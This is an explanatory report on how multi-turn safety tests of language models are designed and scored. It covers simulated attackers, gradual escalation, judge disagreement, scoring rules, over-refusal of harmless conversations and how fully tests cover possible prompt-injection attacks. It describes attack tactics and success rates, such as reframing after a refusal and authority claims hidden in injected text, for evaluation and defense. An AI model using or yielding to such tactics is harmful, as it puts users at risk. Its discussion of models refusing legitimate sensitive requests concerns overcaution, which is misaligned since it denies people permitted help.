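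OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card reports results on three subjects from conversations in which simulated users respond to the model's replies. OpenAI's standard tests, which are an older kind, use fixed conversations based on difficult real cases and score only the final reply. The last column shows results from the older kind for comparison.

| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm | Self-harm, fixed conversations |
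|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 75.3% | 85.7% | 90.4% | 92.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.5% | 95.3% | 95.5% | 96.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97.7% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.0% | 91.5% | 86.8% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.1% | 95.3% | 85.6% | 94.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 98.5% | 97.6% | 94.7% | 96.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 98.9% | 95.7% | 90.5% | 95.4% |

*Share of replies that followed OpenAI's policies.*

On self-harm, GPT-5.6 Sol did better than GPT-5.5 in the fixed conversations and slightly worse with simulated users. OpenAI gives no sample size or margin of error for these scores, so the small decline may be noise. The rates also don't apply to ordinary use, because OpenAI built both tests around cases its earlier models handled badly.

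The results from simulated users and fixed conversations differed more a month later, when OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) update in August put a new version of Sol into ChatGPT. With simulated users, the new version scored 90.1% on self-harm, down from 96.7% for the model it replaced, a drop OpenAI describes as statistically significant. In the fixed conversations, the score barely changed, from 93.7% to 93.4%, and OpenAI found no increase in undesirable responses on self-harm in online testing.

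The simulated users may have pushed in ways that few real people do. But the share of bad replies in the simulation had tripled, from 3.3% to 9.9%, and a similar increase from a very low rate in real use could be hard to detect in an online test. OpenAI said it would investigate the discrepancy.

Anthropic's policy experts specify the simulated user's persona, objectives and tactics, and a Claude model writes the messages. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran 98 such test cases ten times each, varying details such as the user's tone and situation. The table gives results for newer models. Each cell shows first the figure for the model on the API (the interface for developers) with no system prompt, then the figure for the model with the claude.ai system prompt.

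| Model | Child safety | Suicide and self-harm | Election integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 84% / 100% | 60% / 94% | 90% / 88% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 86% / 99% | 69% / 90% | 91% / 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% / 96% | 63% / 90% | 91% / 87% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88% / 98% | 58% / 100% | 88% / 93% |

*Share of conversations in which the model responded appropriately throughout.*

Fable 5.1 gave a harmless reply to 99.3% of single messages about suicide and self-harm without a system prompt, but handled only 60% of conversations appropriately. This gap doesn't measure how much safety the model loses during a conversation, because a reply can be harmless and still fail to offer the right support. Having more chances to fail explains only some of the gap. If every reply had an independent 99.3% chance of being acceptable, 93% of ten-reply conversations would have no failure, and it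 would take about 73 replies to bring that down to 60%.

The 60% figure has a margin of error of 14 points. If that is a 95% margin, it corresponds to about 50 conversations. At ten runs per test case, Anthropic would have tested only about five scenarios. Running the same five again would narrow the margin without testing any new escalation.

Anthropic's policy experts also read multi-turn conversations on other subjects, including violent extremism and influence operations. They found that Fable 5.1 sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. A schedule that tests for premature help needs a user who reveals the purpose late, and one that tests for relaxed limits needs a user who continues after a refusal.

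Later Claude models had mixed results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did better than Opus 5 in conversations about biological weapons but worse in those about surveillance and influence operations. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 responded appropriately throughout 99% of election conversations on the API and 98% on claude.ai. Anthropic has also released a successor to Fable 5.1, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

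Simulated users don't always escalate gradually, even when that is the purpose of the test. In an example Anthropic published for Opus 4.6, the user first asked for fictional customers to test a chatbot. The next message asked for help making fake accounts look real. The model refused, and the user kept reframing the request until switching to a legitimate question at turn 7. On the ladder, the user's messages rate roughly 0, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 0. This mostly tests how the model handles a user who persists after a refusal, and a model could do that well while still being vulnerable to smaller steps. Testers can catch this by grading the messages the simulated user actually sent.

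Changing the model that simulates the user can also change the scores. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote the user's messages in the published examples for Opus 4.6, and Opus 4.6 wrote them in the tests of Fable 5.1. The self-harm score was 82% for Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and 60% for Fable 5.1 in September. The newer model may be worse, but the two scores aren't directly comparable because its test was updated and used a more capable simulated user.

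People can also play the user. Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tested Claude's app and website with accounts representing 13- to 17-year-olds. Claude directed testers who signalled a crisis to crisis services, and held firm when they pushed back or tried to change the subject. This tests the public product with its safeguards, which the API scores above leave out. However, an adult playing a teenager may write differently from a teenager in crisis.

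### When the tester refuses

A language model with safety training may refuse to write the harmful messages that a test requires, or write milder ones. Testers who don't notice this will wrongly conclude that the target resisted the intended attack.

Suppose a schedule reaches the final request in 100 conversations. The tester refuses to write it in 50 of them, and the target complies in 20 of the other 50. Counting the tester's refusals as safe results gives a failure rate of 20%, and excluding those conversations gives 40%. The 40% figure may be wrong too, because the tester probably refused the worst requests, and the target may handle those differently. If the tester had written all 100 requests, the rate could have been anywhere from 20% to 70%.

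ADVERSA stops a conversation after the attacker refuses twice in a row. This prevents endless turns without an attack, but a conversation that ends this way is still weak evidence about the target.

MultiTurnPSB, the test of medical chatbots, faces a similar risk because GPT-4o-mini, an ordinary safety-trained model, played the user. Tester refusals alone wouldn't easily explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5 became safer with each turn, since GPT-4.1-mini faced the same tester and still gave unsafe replies nearly 80% of the time. But GPT-4o-mini may have backed down more often after Claude's firm refusals, which would exaggerate Claude's improvement. Counting the tester's refusals separately for each target and turn would help show whether this happened.

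One solution is a "helpful-only" tester, a version of a model without the safety training. Anthropic uses one for its 400-call cybersecurity test. Most outside researchers don't have access to helpful-only versions of the leading models, so they may have to train an open-weight model to play the attacker, which can cause a different problem.

### When the tester keeps using the same trick

A tester trained only to succeed gains little from looking for a second approach once the first one works. Suppose one approach succeeds 30% of the time and nine others succeed 20% of the time. A tester that maximises its success rate will use the first approach every time. If the developer then fixes the weakness that approach exploits, the tester's success rate may fall to zero even though the other nine still work.

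Some results for Claude Haiku 5.5 fit this pattern, although they concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker against earlier Claude models. Anthropic reports that when the agent was operating a computer, 19% of the automated attacker's attempts worked against Claude Haiku 4.5, but less than 0.1% against Haiku 5.5.

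On a separate benchmark, in which Haiku 5.5 operated a computer through its screen, attackers had a 24.4% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance, at least one of 15 would succeed about 1.5% of the time. The two tests use different scenarios, which may explain some of the difference. Still, the near-zero result from the trained attacker doesn't mean that few attacks work.

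Researchers can check for this problem by measuring how varied the testing program's approaches are. They can also reward the program for finding approaches it hasn't used before, or retrain it against each new model. New human testers are another useful check, since they are less likely to share the program's habits.

### Letting others repeat the schedule

For other evaluators to repeat an escalation test, its report should state:

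- the starting level, step size, response to refusals and stopping rule, with a definition of each level;
- who or what wrote the messages, including the exact version of any model, its instructions and whether it had safety training;
- what the tester could see, such as the judge's scores or notices that a safeguard had blocked a message, and whether it could delete exchanges;
- the exact version of the target, its system prompt and safeguards, and which model wrote any earlier replies;
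- the number of scenarios, the number of runs of each, the levels that the messages actually reached and how often the tester refused.

Even a full description of how an adaptive tester chooses its steps won't reproduce the same conversations. Another team can follow the same rule and check for a similar failure rate over many runs. Repeating the exact test requires the transcripts, and a transcript of a successful attack is also useful to an attacker.

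Evaluators can publish much of the schedule without the conversation's wording. A sequence such as "0, 1, 2, 3, 4 (refused), 3, 4, 5" shows how the conversation escalated. Evaluators should also name the general tactic, because the sequence leaves it out and Cisco's success rates ranged from about 20% to 30% depending on the multi-turn strategy.

Li and colleagues labelled each conversation in MHJ with its main tactic and published the set after removing sensitive and export-controlled information. This let other researchers run the conversations on newer models, as Song and colleagues did. But developers can also train on a public set, and a model that has learned to refuse those conversations may still fail on new ones.

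For the most dangerous subjects, evaluators could share the full transcripts confidentially with an independent evaluator and publish a complete example with a harmless goal, such as getting the model to reveal a made-up password. Outsiders could then check how the tester chooses its steps and responds to refusals. They would still have to rely on the independent evaluator to judge whether the report rates the severity of the real messages correctly.

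## What counts as a failure in a conversation

A conversation contains many replies, so an evaluator needs a rule for turning judgements of single replies into one result. Two evaluators who use different rules can report failure rates of 0% and 100% for the same transcripts. Three rules are common. The evaluator can fail a conversation if its last reply is harmful, fail it if any reply is harmful, or report the share of replies that were acceptable without passing or failing the conversation.

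Suppose a tester runs ten conversations of ten replies each, and the model gives one harmful reply in each conversation, at turn 6. The last reply in every conversation is acceptable, so the failure rate under the first rule is 0%. Under the second rule it is 100%, because every conversation contains a harmful reply. The third rule measures the share of acceptable replies, which is 90 out of 100, or 90%.

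| Where the ten harmful replies fall | Failure rate, last reply | Failure rate, any reply | Acceptable replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in each conversation, at turn 6 | 0% | 100% | 90% |
| One in each conversation, at turn 10 | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| All ten in one conversation | 10% | 10% | 90% |

### The case for scoring only the last reply

In *SEMA-AUTO*, a study of automated multi-turn attacks, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) score only the last reply and defend this choice in an appendix. Their main argument is that counting any harmful reply as a failure gives a multi-turn tester several chances. Without a turn budget, the tester could keep asking until a reply failed by luck. With a budget of *N* turns, the fair comparison would be a single-turn tester with *N* attempts. Scoring only the last reply gives every tester one attempt. They also argue that a tester who can't tell when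 an attack has worked is finding failures by chance.

This is reasonable for comparing attack methods, but it is a poor measure of safety. A user who receives harmful content at turn 6 still has it, whatever the model writes at turn 7. Feng and colleagues accept this point and report a separate rate that counts any harmful reply in the first ten turns. The two rates can rank attack methods differently, as in these results on GPT-4o, an old model.

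| Method | Last reply | Any of the first ten replies |
|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 28.3% | 31.2% |
| GOAT | 18.5% | 61.9% |

*Share of AdvBench requests on which the attack succeeded.*

Crescendo stops when its own judge reports a success. GOAT, another automated attack, always uses all ten turns, so it often continues after a success and ends on a refusal. The last-reply rate therefore depends heavily on when the tester stops. If the tester in the worked example had stopped at turn 6, the failure rate would have been 100% instead of 0%, even though the model behaved the same way.

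The equal-calls comparison described earlier deals with the extra chances without ignoring any harmful reply.

### Matching the rule to the threat model

If the threat model is a person with little skill who wants harmful content, a harmful reply at any turn should count as a failure. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) follows this rule by checking the entire conversation for harmful content. The resulting failure rate means little unless it is reported with the turn budget.

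None of the three rules works when an expert has a long task or when the attack targets an agent. Evaluators should instead score the completed task in the first case and the state of the system in the second.

The share of acceptable replies suits conversations with distressed users, where slightly poor replies are common and mostly do damage by adding up. But harmless opening turns inflate it. In an escalation that goes through levels 0 to 5 of the severity ladder, the model should help with the first four requests. If it also complies with the last two, 67% of its replies are acceptable, even though it should have declined both. With 20 harmless opening turns instead of four, the figure would be 91%.

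Evaluators can avoid this by grading the requests and reporting the share for each grade. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers an open-weight model, describes a similar approach in which people label each user turn by how harmful the request is, and whether a reply passes depends on that label. Evaluators can also report the share at each depth, as Salmani and Lewis do, so that a late decline stays visible.

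A conversation can have a high share of acceptable replies even if the one bad reply encouraged a suicide. Evaluators could list a few failures too serious to average and count any occurrence of them. The last reply is also useful because it shows whether a model that handled something badly has since corrected itself.

### Harm spread over several replies

All three rules rely on the judge scoring each reply separately, but sometimes each reply looks acceptable and the harm comes from combining them.

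Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026), in *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*, built a test from 432 malicious scenarios, each with a goal that splits naturally into at least three stages. In one example, the goal is a campaign to draw particular teenagers into drug use. One reply analyses the teenagers' vulnerabilities and another invents a fictional peer. A youth worker might ask for the first and a novelist for the second, so a judge who saw only one of these replies would have little reason to fail it.

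Guo and colleagues used the 132 malicious scenarios they kept for evaluation to compare asking for the whole goal at once with working towards it in a conversation.

| Model | Whole goal in one request | Same goal over a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.85% | 86.36% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.76% | 42.42% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.00% | 14.39% |

*Harm score. For GPT-5-mini, the percentages match 0 and 19 of the 132 scenarios.*

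Harm spread over replies does not explain all of this large gap. A request that states the whole goal is about the easiest kind to refuse, and the conversations gave the user roughly four chances instead of one. Some of the conversations probably also contain a reply that would fail by itself. To separate these cases, a judge could score each reply alone and then the whole conversation. If 30 of 100 conversations failed as a whole and 22 of those contained a reply that failed alone, the other 8 would be cases of spread harm. This matters to developers because better refusals might fix the 22 but probably not the 8.

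A judge has to see the user's messages and all the replies to detect harm that is spread across a conversation. The judging instructions in *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (2026) include a separate score for a reply that has no harmful wording but conveys harm in the context of the full conversation. Under the same instructions, the judge treats a reply as harmless if it corrects dangerous advice from an earlier turn. Without this rule, a judge that sees the full conversation may mark the correction as harmful because of the earlier advice.

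It also helps to know when the harm became recognisable. *TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026), a method for training models to resist multi-turn attacks, cuts each conversation off after every user message and has a model rate the risk at each point. An evaluator could do the same to find the turn at which a careful model should have stopped helping. Testers can tell the judge what the user was after, but a deployed safeguard has to guess. A judge that detects harm spread across several turns when it knows the goal may therefore miss it in deployment.

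When users are distressed, the judge can't be given a goal to check for and has to look for warning signs that build up. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) examines 6,237 chatbot replies from 705 of the DelusionEval conversations for risk factors for psychological harm. Different risk factors appeared in the same reply 3.6 to 15.3 times as often as they would have if they were independent, and the same one tended to recur in the next reply. The paper treats one detection as insufficient evidence of harm and repeated detections as more informative. That seems right, although the clustering doesn't show that one bad reply leads to another, because a few conversations that were bad throughout would produce the same pattern.

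### How much the judge matters

Zhang and colleagues measured how the choice of judge affected the results in MT-JailBench, their comparison of five attack methods. They first scored each method with its own judge, then counted a success only if three judges agreed.

| Method | GPT-4o, own judge | GPT-4o, all three | GPT-5, own judge | GPT-5, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 64.8% | 24.1% | 19.0% |
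| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8% | 17.6% | 71.1% | 12.0% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 72.6% | 56.6% | 37.7% |
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 49.1% | 81.1% | 20.8% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 43.4% | 35.2% | 25.8% |

On GPT-4o, Foot-in-the-Door beats Crescendo by 13 points when each method uses its own judge, but loses by 47 points when all three judges must agree that an attack succeeded. Zhang and colleagues explain that multi-turn attacks often end somewhere between success and failure. For example, a model may give useful information along the way and then refuse the final request, and a permissive judge will count that as a success.

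The 17.6% isn't necessarily the true rate either. Adding a judge to a rule that requires agreement can lower the result but never raise it. And if a method stops once its own judge records a success, it never tries for the fuller answer that a stricter judge would require. The strictness of the criterion can matter as much as the choice of judge. *AMT-X* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports success rates of 97.6–100% under a lenient criterion and 66.7–78.6% under one that requires complete, usable detail, a gap of up to 33 points.

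Newer judges disagree too. *X-AgentRed* (2026), a test of personal agents, used Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 as judges.

| Tested model | GPT-5.6 as judge | Claude Opus 5 as judge | Both judges | Either judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 23.6% | 46.0% | 19.6% | 50.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 39.6% | 52.8% | 31.6% | 60.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.4% | 28.8% | 18.0% | 33.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19.6% | 16.4% | 7.6% | 28.4% |

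*Share of scenarios with a harmful outcome.*

Claude Opus 5 was the stricter judge for every model except the one from its own developer. That would fit a bias towards related models, though one exception among four could easily be chance. Judges can also report similar totals without agreeing on individual scenarios. In the last row, the two judges reported 16.4% and 19.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, but they agreed on fewer than half of the scenarios that either one counted.

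In ADVERSA, three judges scored each reply from 1 (a firm refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and all three agreed on each of the four successful attacks. Most disagreement was over whether a refusal was firm or soft, which doesn't affect the success rate. This is weak evidence that judges would agree on gradual escalation, which tends to produce partial answers, because three of the four successes were complete answers to the first message, which are easy to recognise. Owiredu-Ashley notes that in several other turns a single judge's score would have given the wrong result. The judges saw only the current reply, so they couldn't have detected harm spread over several replies. Each tested model was also one of its own judges, and 15 conversations were too few to measure any bias from that.

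A judge may score the same reply differently the second time. Feng and colleagues took conversations that Crescendo had ended because its judge reported a success, and had the same judge score the same reply again. It confirmed only 82.8% of the successes. Most of the rest, about 12% of the reported successes, scored 0 out of 100 the second time. X-Teaming's judge confirmed 92.0%. These figures cover only replies that the judge had already accepted once, a group likely to include more chance acceptances, so the judge may be more consistent across all replies. They are still a good reason to have a different judge check every success after the attack has finished.

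Evaluators usually validate a judge by comparing its labels with people's. For Beam, three people labelled each of 600 replies, and the judge matched the majority on 91.5% of them. But when failures are rare, a judge can agree with people on most replies and still greatly misestimate the failure rate. Suppose 2% of replies are really harmful, and the judge catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It will agree with people on about 95% of replies, but the failure rate it reports will be 6.7%, more than three times the true rate.

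The evaluator can correct for this if the validation gives both error rates. Let *m* be the measured failure rate, *r* the share of harmful replies that the judge catches, and *f* the share of acceptable replies that it wrongly flags. The true rate is then:

p = (m − f) / (r − f)

With the numbers above, the corrected failure rate is (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.9 − 0.05) = 2%. The correction works only if the human-labelled sample resembles the replies in the test. A judge validated on single replies may have quite different error rates at turn 20 of an escalation.

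### Weighting failures by severity

A success rate counts a vague hint and a complete set of instructions equally. Dimino and colleagues, who tested models on financial misconduct, address this with a score that takes severity into account. Three judges label each reply as a refusal, a safe alternative or a harmful disclosure. With the study's settings, the score for one reply is:

0.5S − 0.5Hw(1 − 0.2d) − 0.1D

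*S* and *H* are the shares of judges who chose "safe alternative" and "harmful disclosure". The severity weight *w* is 1/3 for low, 2/3 for medium and 1 for high, averaged over the judges who called the reply harmful. *d* is the share of judges who noticed a legal or ethical disclaimer. *D* measures disagreement, from 0 when all three judges choose the same label to 1 when they all choose different ones. If the judges are unanimous, a high-severity disclosure with no disclaimer scores −0.5, a low-severity one with a disclaimer scores about −0.13, a refusal scores 0 and a safe alternative scores 0.5. The model's score is the average over all replies.

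The score can distinguish models with the same success rate, and it can also rank models differently. After five turns, Olmo-3-32B-Think and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had both failed on 98.6% of requests, but they scored −0.363 and −0.338, respectively. Nemotron-3-Nano had failed on 95.9% of requests and Qwen3-30B-A3B on 80.1%, yet Nemotron scored slightly better, at −0.266 against −0.271.

It is hard to tell from the score why Nemotron did better. Its disclosures may have been less severe, or it may have offered more safe alternatives or divided the judges less often. Credit for safe alternatives can also hide serious failures. A model that gives a severe disclosure half the time and a safe alternative the other half averages 0, the same as a model that always refuses. The weights also treat three minor disclosures as equal to one severe one, which few people would accept for biological weapons.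 Reporting the number of failures at each severity level would avoid these problems and let readers choose their own weights.

### Refusing harmless conversations

A model that refused every request would never produce a harmful reply, so a test also has to measure how often a model refuses people who want nothing harmful. Such refusals may be a worse problem in conversation, because a nurse asking about overdoses, or a novelist researching a poisoning, can easily ask a series of increasingly specific questions that looks like gradual escalation. Miah and colleagues argue that existing defences against multi-turn attacks often fail to distinguish harmless conversations like these from attacks. To train their own model to make the distinction, they wrote 600 conversations in which up to three earlier exchanges escalate towards a final request that is sensitive but harmless.

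The harmless conversations need to be as long as the harmful ones. A model that refuses anything on a sensitive subject after turn 5 would pass every escalation test in which the harmful request comes at turn 8. It would also answer every harmless question in a single-turn test, so it would appear both safe and helpful. But in harmless ten-turn conversations on the same subjects, it would refuse half the requests. Guo and colleagues nearly match the lengths, averaging 4.2 steps in their malicious scenarios and 3.8 in their 446 benign ones.

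These controls could change how we read an apparent improvement. In MultiTurnPSB, the test of medical chatbots, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave fewer unsafe replies with every turn of pressure. If it also became more likely to refuse harmless follow-up questions, some of that improvement would come from a general rise in refusals.

Harmless conversations also help estimate how often the judge flags replies by mistake. If nobody asked for anything harmful and the judge still flags 5% of the replies, most of those flags are probably mistakes, and 5% is a rough estimate of *f*. The conversations should cover the same sensitive subjects as the harmful ones, since a judge is most likely to raise false alarms on those subjects.

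Some models refuse at first but help once the user explains. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) tests for this by having the user clarify a harmless purpose and checking whether the model becomes helpful again. A model that accepts every explanation would do very well with honest users, but it would also help people who lie about a harmful purpose, so a fair test would include both.

Evaluators should report harmful compliance and unjustified refusal separately. The scoring guide in *MTMCS-Bench* gives the lowest score, 1 out of 5, both to a model that provides detailed harmful instructions and to one that refuses every turn without good reason. A developer who sees only the 1 can't tell whether the model needs to refuse more or less.

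## What coverage means and how it can be measured

A failure rate applies only to the conversations an evaluator ran. Coverage is how much of a stated space of possible attacks, or of real use, those conversations examined. Evaluators use the word for three different things:

- Category coverage is the share of a list, such as harm topics or languages, that the test includes.
- Failure coverage is the share of the ways a model can fail that the test has found.
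- Use coverage is the share of real conversations that resemble enough of the test conversations.

A test can score high on one of these and low on the others. The table shows three invented tests of a model with 12 ways of failing, a number nobody would know in practice.

| Test | Harm topics included | Ways of failing found | Real use covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trick, tried on every topic | 10 of 10 | 1 of 12 | Under 1% |
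| Many tricks, all on one topic | 1 of 10 | 9 of 12 | Under 1% |
| A random sample of ordinary conversations | 3 of 10 | 1 of 12 | 90% |

Published scores can overstate coverage in the same way. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) counts a category as covered once the tester finds at least one failure in it. The paper reports full coverage of six categories on the model GPT-OSS-20B, based on 47 failures, but six failures, one per category, would have produced the same score.

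If coverage counts only the categories in which the model failed, the score depends on both how broad the test was and how weak the model is. A thorough test of a very safe model would find few failures and therefore score low on coverage. Evaluators should report separately which categories they tested and in which ones the model failed.

The number of conversations in a test set is a poor guide to any kind of coverage. RedQueen, a multi-turn set, contains 56,000 conversations, made from 1,400 harmful requests and 40 templates. Song and colleagues counted only 656 distinct requests in it after removing near-duplicates. MHJ, which was written by human red teamers, has 406 distinct requests in 537 conversations.

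### Combinations multiply quickly

Suppose an evaluator wants to test 10 harm topics, 5 escalation styles, 5 conversation lengths and 4 languages. That makes 10 × 5 × 5 × 4 = 1,000 combinations. With 200 conversations, the evaluator can cover at most a fifth of them. If the evaluator chose combinations at random, they would cover about 181, because some would repeat.

The evaluator could still truthfully report that the test included every topic, style, length and language. It takes only ten conversations to do that.

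One conversation per combination also gives very little information. If a model fails 30% of the time in one combination, a single conversation will miss the failure 70% of the time. Five conversations for each of the 1,000 combinations would make 5,000, and a second version of the system prompt would double that.

The numbers grow even faster when an attack can combine several techniques. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) uses a list of 132 narrow techniques for attacking AI agents, which gives 8,646 ways to choose two and over six billion ways to choose six. Nobody can test every combination, so the evaluator has to decide which ones matter.

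### Testing every pair

Software testers have the same problem with programs that have many settings. A common partial remedy is a pairwise design, a small set of tests that includes every combination of values for each pair of settings.

The example has 205 such pairs, such as "medical topic, French" or "slow escalation, 20 turns". Covering them takes at least 50 conversations, because there are 10 × 5 pairs of a topic and a style alone. Fifty are also enough:

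1. Number the values of each factor from 0, and run every topic with every style.
2. For the length, add the topic number to the style number, divide by 5 and use the remainder.
3. For the language, add twice the topic number to the style number, divide by 5 and use the remainder. If the remainder is 4, use any language.

These 50 conversations include only 5% of the combinations but every pair of values. An evaluator with 200 conversations could run each of the 50 four times. Covering every set of three values would take at least 250 conversations, which is more than this evaluator has.

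A pairwise design assumes that a failure depends on at most two of the factors. Suppose a model fails only when someone escalates slowly, on a medical topic, in Swahili. The 50 conversations include a quarter of the possible combinations of topic, style and language, so they have a 75% chance of missing this one. The assumption is reasonable for many programs, but it is hard to justify for a language model, whose reply depends on the whole conversation.

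The design also assumes that a failure will appear whenever its cause is present, which is often true of software bugs but usually not of models. If a particular topic and style together produce a failure 30% of the time, there is a 24% chance that it won't appear in any of four conversations with that topic and style.

Finally, the evaluator must be able to set each factor independently, which isn't always possible. An escalation that rises from level 0 to level 5 one level at a time won't fit into three turns, and an adaptive tester may abandon the style it was given. The evaluator should therefore count the pairs of factor values that occurred in the actual conversations.

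All of this relies on a list that people wrote. *RACC* (2026) instead measures which concepts a set of test prompts activates inside the model, both alone and in combination. Adding jailbreaks to one set of prompts raised a measure of combined concepts by 26.78% on average, about twice as much as the comparison additions did. This method might reveal combinations that nobody thought to list, but it requires access to the model's internals, and a new combination of concepts doesn't necessarily expose a new failure.

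### How much of real use the test resembles

A pairwise design treats a rare combination and a common one alike. To measure use coverage, the evaluator needs to know how often each kind of conversation occurs. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, propose a measure of the part that a dataset leaves out:

B(τ) = Σ P(x), over all kinds *x* with N(x) < τ

*P*(*x*) is the share of real use that belongs to kind *x*, *N*(*x*) is the number of examples of that kind in the data, and *τ* is the smallest number of examples that the evaluator considers enough.

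Suppose 90% of real conversations have three turns or fewer, but an evaluator worried about escalation runs only 10 of 200 test conversations in that range. If a range needs at least 20 test conversations to count as covered, the blind-spot mass is at least 90%.

That test could still be sensible. Pal and colleagues also describe a version that weights each kind of use by its risk. If a long conversation carries 50 times the risk of a short one, the 10% of conversations that are long account for about 85% of the total risk, so the test would cover most of the risk even though it covers very little of the use.

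Measured coverage depends heavily on how finely the evaluator divides real use. Pal and colleagues studied wearable motion sensors and hospital admissions, not language models. In one set of sensor data, classifying situations by sensor tilt and movement intensity as well as activity raised the number of kinds from 14 to 78. With the finest divisions, about 95% of use fell into kinds with fewer than five examples. A chatbot evaluator who divides conversations by topic, length, language and the user's state of mind can expect something similar.

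Pal and colleagues estimated the shares of use from the same data they were testing for coverage. Doing this with a red-teaming test would be a mistake, because the evaluator chose its conversations for being dangerous. The shares have to come from a sample of real conversations, which usually only the developer can take.

### Variety among the failures

Evaluators can measure failure coverage only indirectly, because they don't know how many ways a model can fail. They can at least check whether the failures they found are all alike.

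He, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *ASPIRE*, do this for prompt injection attacks on AI agents. They count two successes as different vulnerabilities if they differ in the harmful consequence, the method of injection or the place where the attacker hid the instructions. They also report two indices of variety. Let *p*ₖ be the share of successes in category *k*, out of *K* categories. The Gini-Simpson index is:

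D = 1 − Σ pₖ²

This is the chance that two successes drawn at random (putting the first back before drawing the second) belong to different categories. Normalised entropy is:

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ / ln K

It runs from 0, when all successes fall into one category, to 1, when they are spread evenly. Categories with no successes add nothing to the sum.

The table shows three testers that each had 200 successes across five escalation styles.

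| Successes in each style | Gini-Simpson index | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 40, 40, 40, 40, 40 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 160, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| 100, 100, 0, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.43 |

The indices rank the last two testers in opposite orders. The Gini-Simpson index depends mostly on the share of successes in the most common categories, so it is lower for the tester with 160 successes in one style. Entropy is more sensitive to rare categories, so it is lower for the tester that never succeeded with three of the styles. Both are therefore worth reporting.

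*K* has to be the number of categories on the full list. If the evaluator counted only the categories with a success, the last tester would have a *K* of 2 and the maximum entropy of 1.00.

A success rate can't replace these measures, as results from He and colleagues show. A version of their program that only followed up promising attacks succeeded in 45.5% of tests and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities. A version that only looked for new ones succeeded less often, in 40.0% of tests, but found 81. The full program, which did both, succeeded in 52.4% of tests and found 96.

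The same problem affects comparisons of defences. Damianakis and Psounis point out that PI-Guard, the defence that lowered ASPIRE's success rate most, removed 12.5% of the distinct vulnerabilities, while MELON removed 18.8%. Neither defence reduced the number of injection methods that worked at least once. A developer who looked only at success rates would have chosen PI-Guard and might have missed both findings.

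### Comparing testers fairly

Damianakis and Psounis built AutoPI, a program that tries each attack technique on their list in turn, and compared it with programs designed mainly for a high success rate. They count a technique as covered once at least one successful attack uses it. The list has three levels of detail. These are some of the results against the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B.

| Tester | Scenarios broken | Classes, of 6 | Techniques, of 34 | Sub-techniques, of 132 |
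|---|---|---|---|---|
| CtH | 84.1% | 6 | 21 | 38 |
| AutoPI, refining one known attack | 68.2% | 5 | 20 | 35 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 6 | 22 | 48 |
| AutoPI, trying the whole list | 42.9% | 6 | 31 | 78 |

*Success rates are at equal computing cost. The coverage counts for CtH and PIMiner come from longer runs.*

CtH broke about twice as many scenarios as AutoPI's full run but used fewer techniques. Over 99% of its successes included a claim of authority. CtH's coverage is 100%, 62% or 29%, depending on which level of the list the evaluator reports.

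A tester with more successes has more chances to show a new technique, so Damianakis and Psounis also compared the testers at equal numbers of successes. They repeatedly drew 98 successes at random from each tester and counted the techniques in each sample. The samples covered an average of 22.9 techniques for AutoPI's full run, 20.4 for PIMiner and 16.5 for CtH. The order stayed the same, but AutoPI's lead over PIMiner shrank from nine techniques to 2.5.

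AutoPI tries the same ready-made attack first in every scenario, which reduces the variety of its attacks when that first one succeeds. In the scenarios where the ready-made attack failed, AutoPI had the higher technique count, 26.0 to 20.8.

A harder problem is that the measurement may be circular. AutoPI writes its attacks from the same list that Damianakis and Psounis use to count them, so it could score well just by following the list. To check for this, they had a separate model label each successful attack from its text alone, without access to the intended technique. The model found the intended sub-technique in only 73% of the labelled successes from AutoPI's pass through the list, so the labels do not simply repeat the instructions.

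They also measured variety without using the list. They masked the goal of each attack, had a model turn the remaining text into a vector, and calculated the average distance between vectors. Across all scenarios, AutoPI scored higher than PIMiner with one model (0.47 to 0.45) and lower with the other. AutoPI scored higher with both models only in the scenarios where the ready-made attack had failed. The evidence that AutoPI's attacks are generally more varied is therefore weaker than its count of 31 techniques suggests.

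### What carries over to conversations

AutoPI and ASPIRE both test attacks on agents, but the indices and the equal-numbers comparison work for any set of labelled failures. An evaluator of conversations would need different labels, and could reasonably start with the harm topic, the main escalation tactic and the way the model failed (a complete answer, a harmful partial answer or harm spread over several replies).

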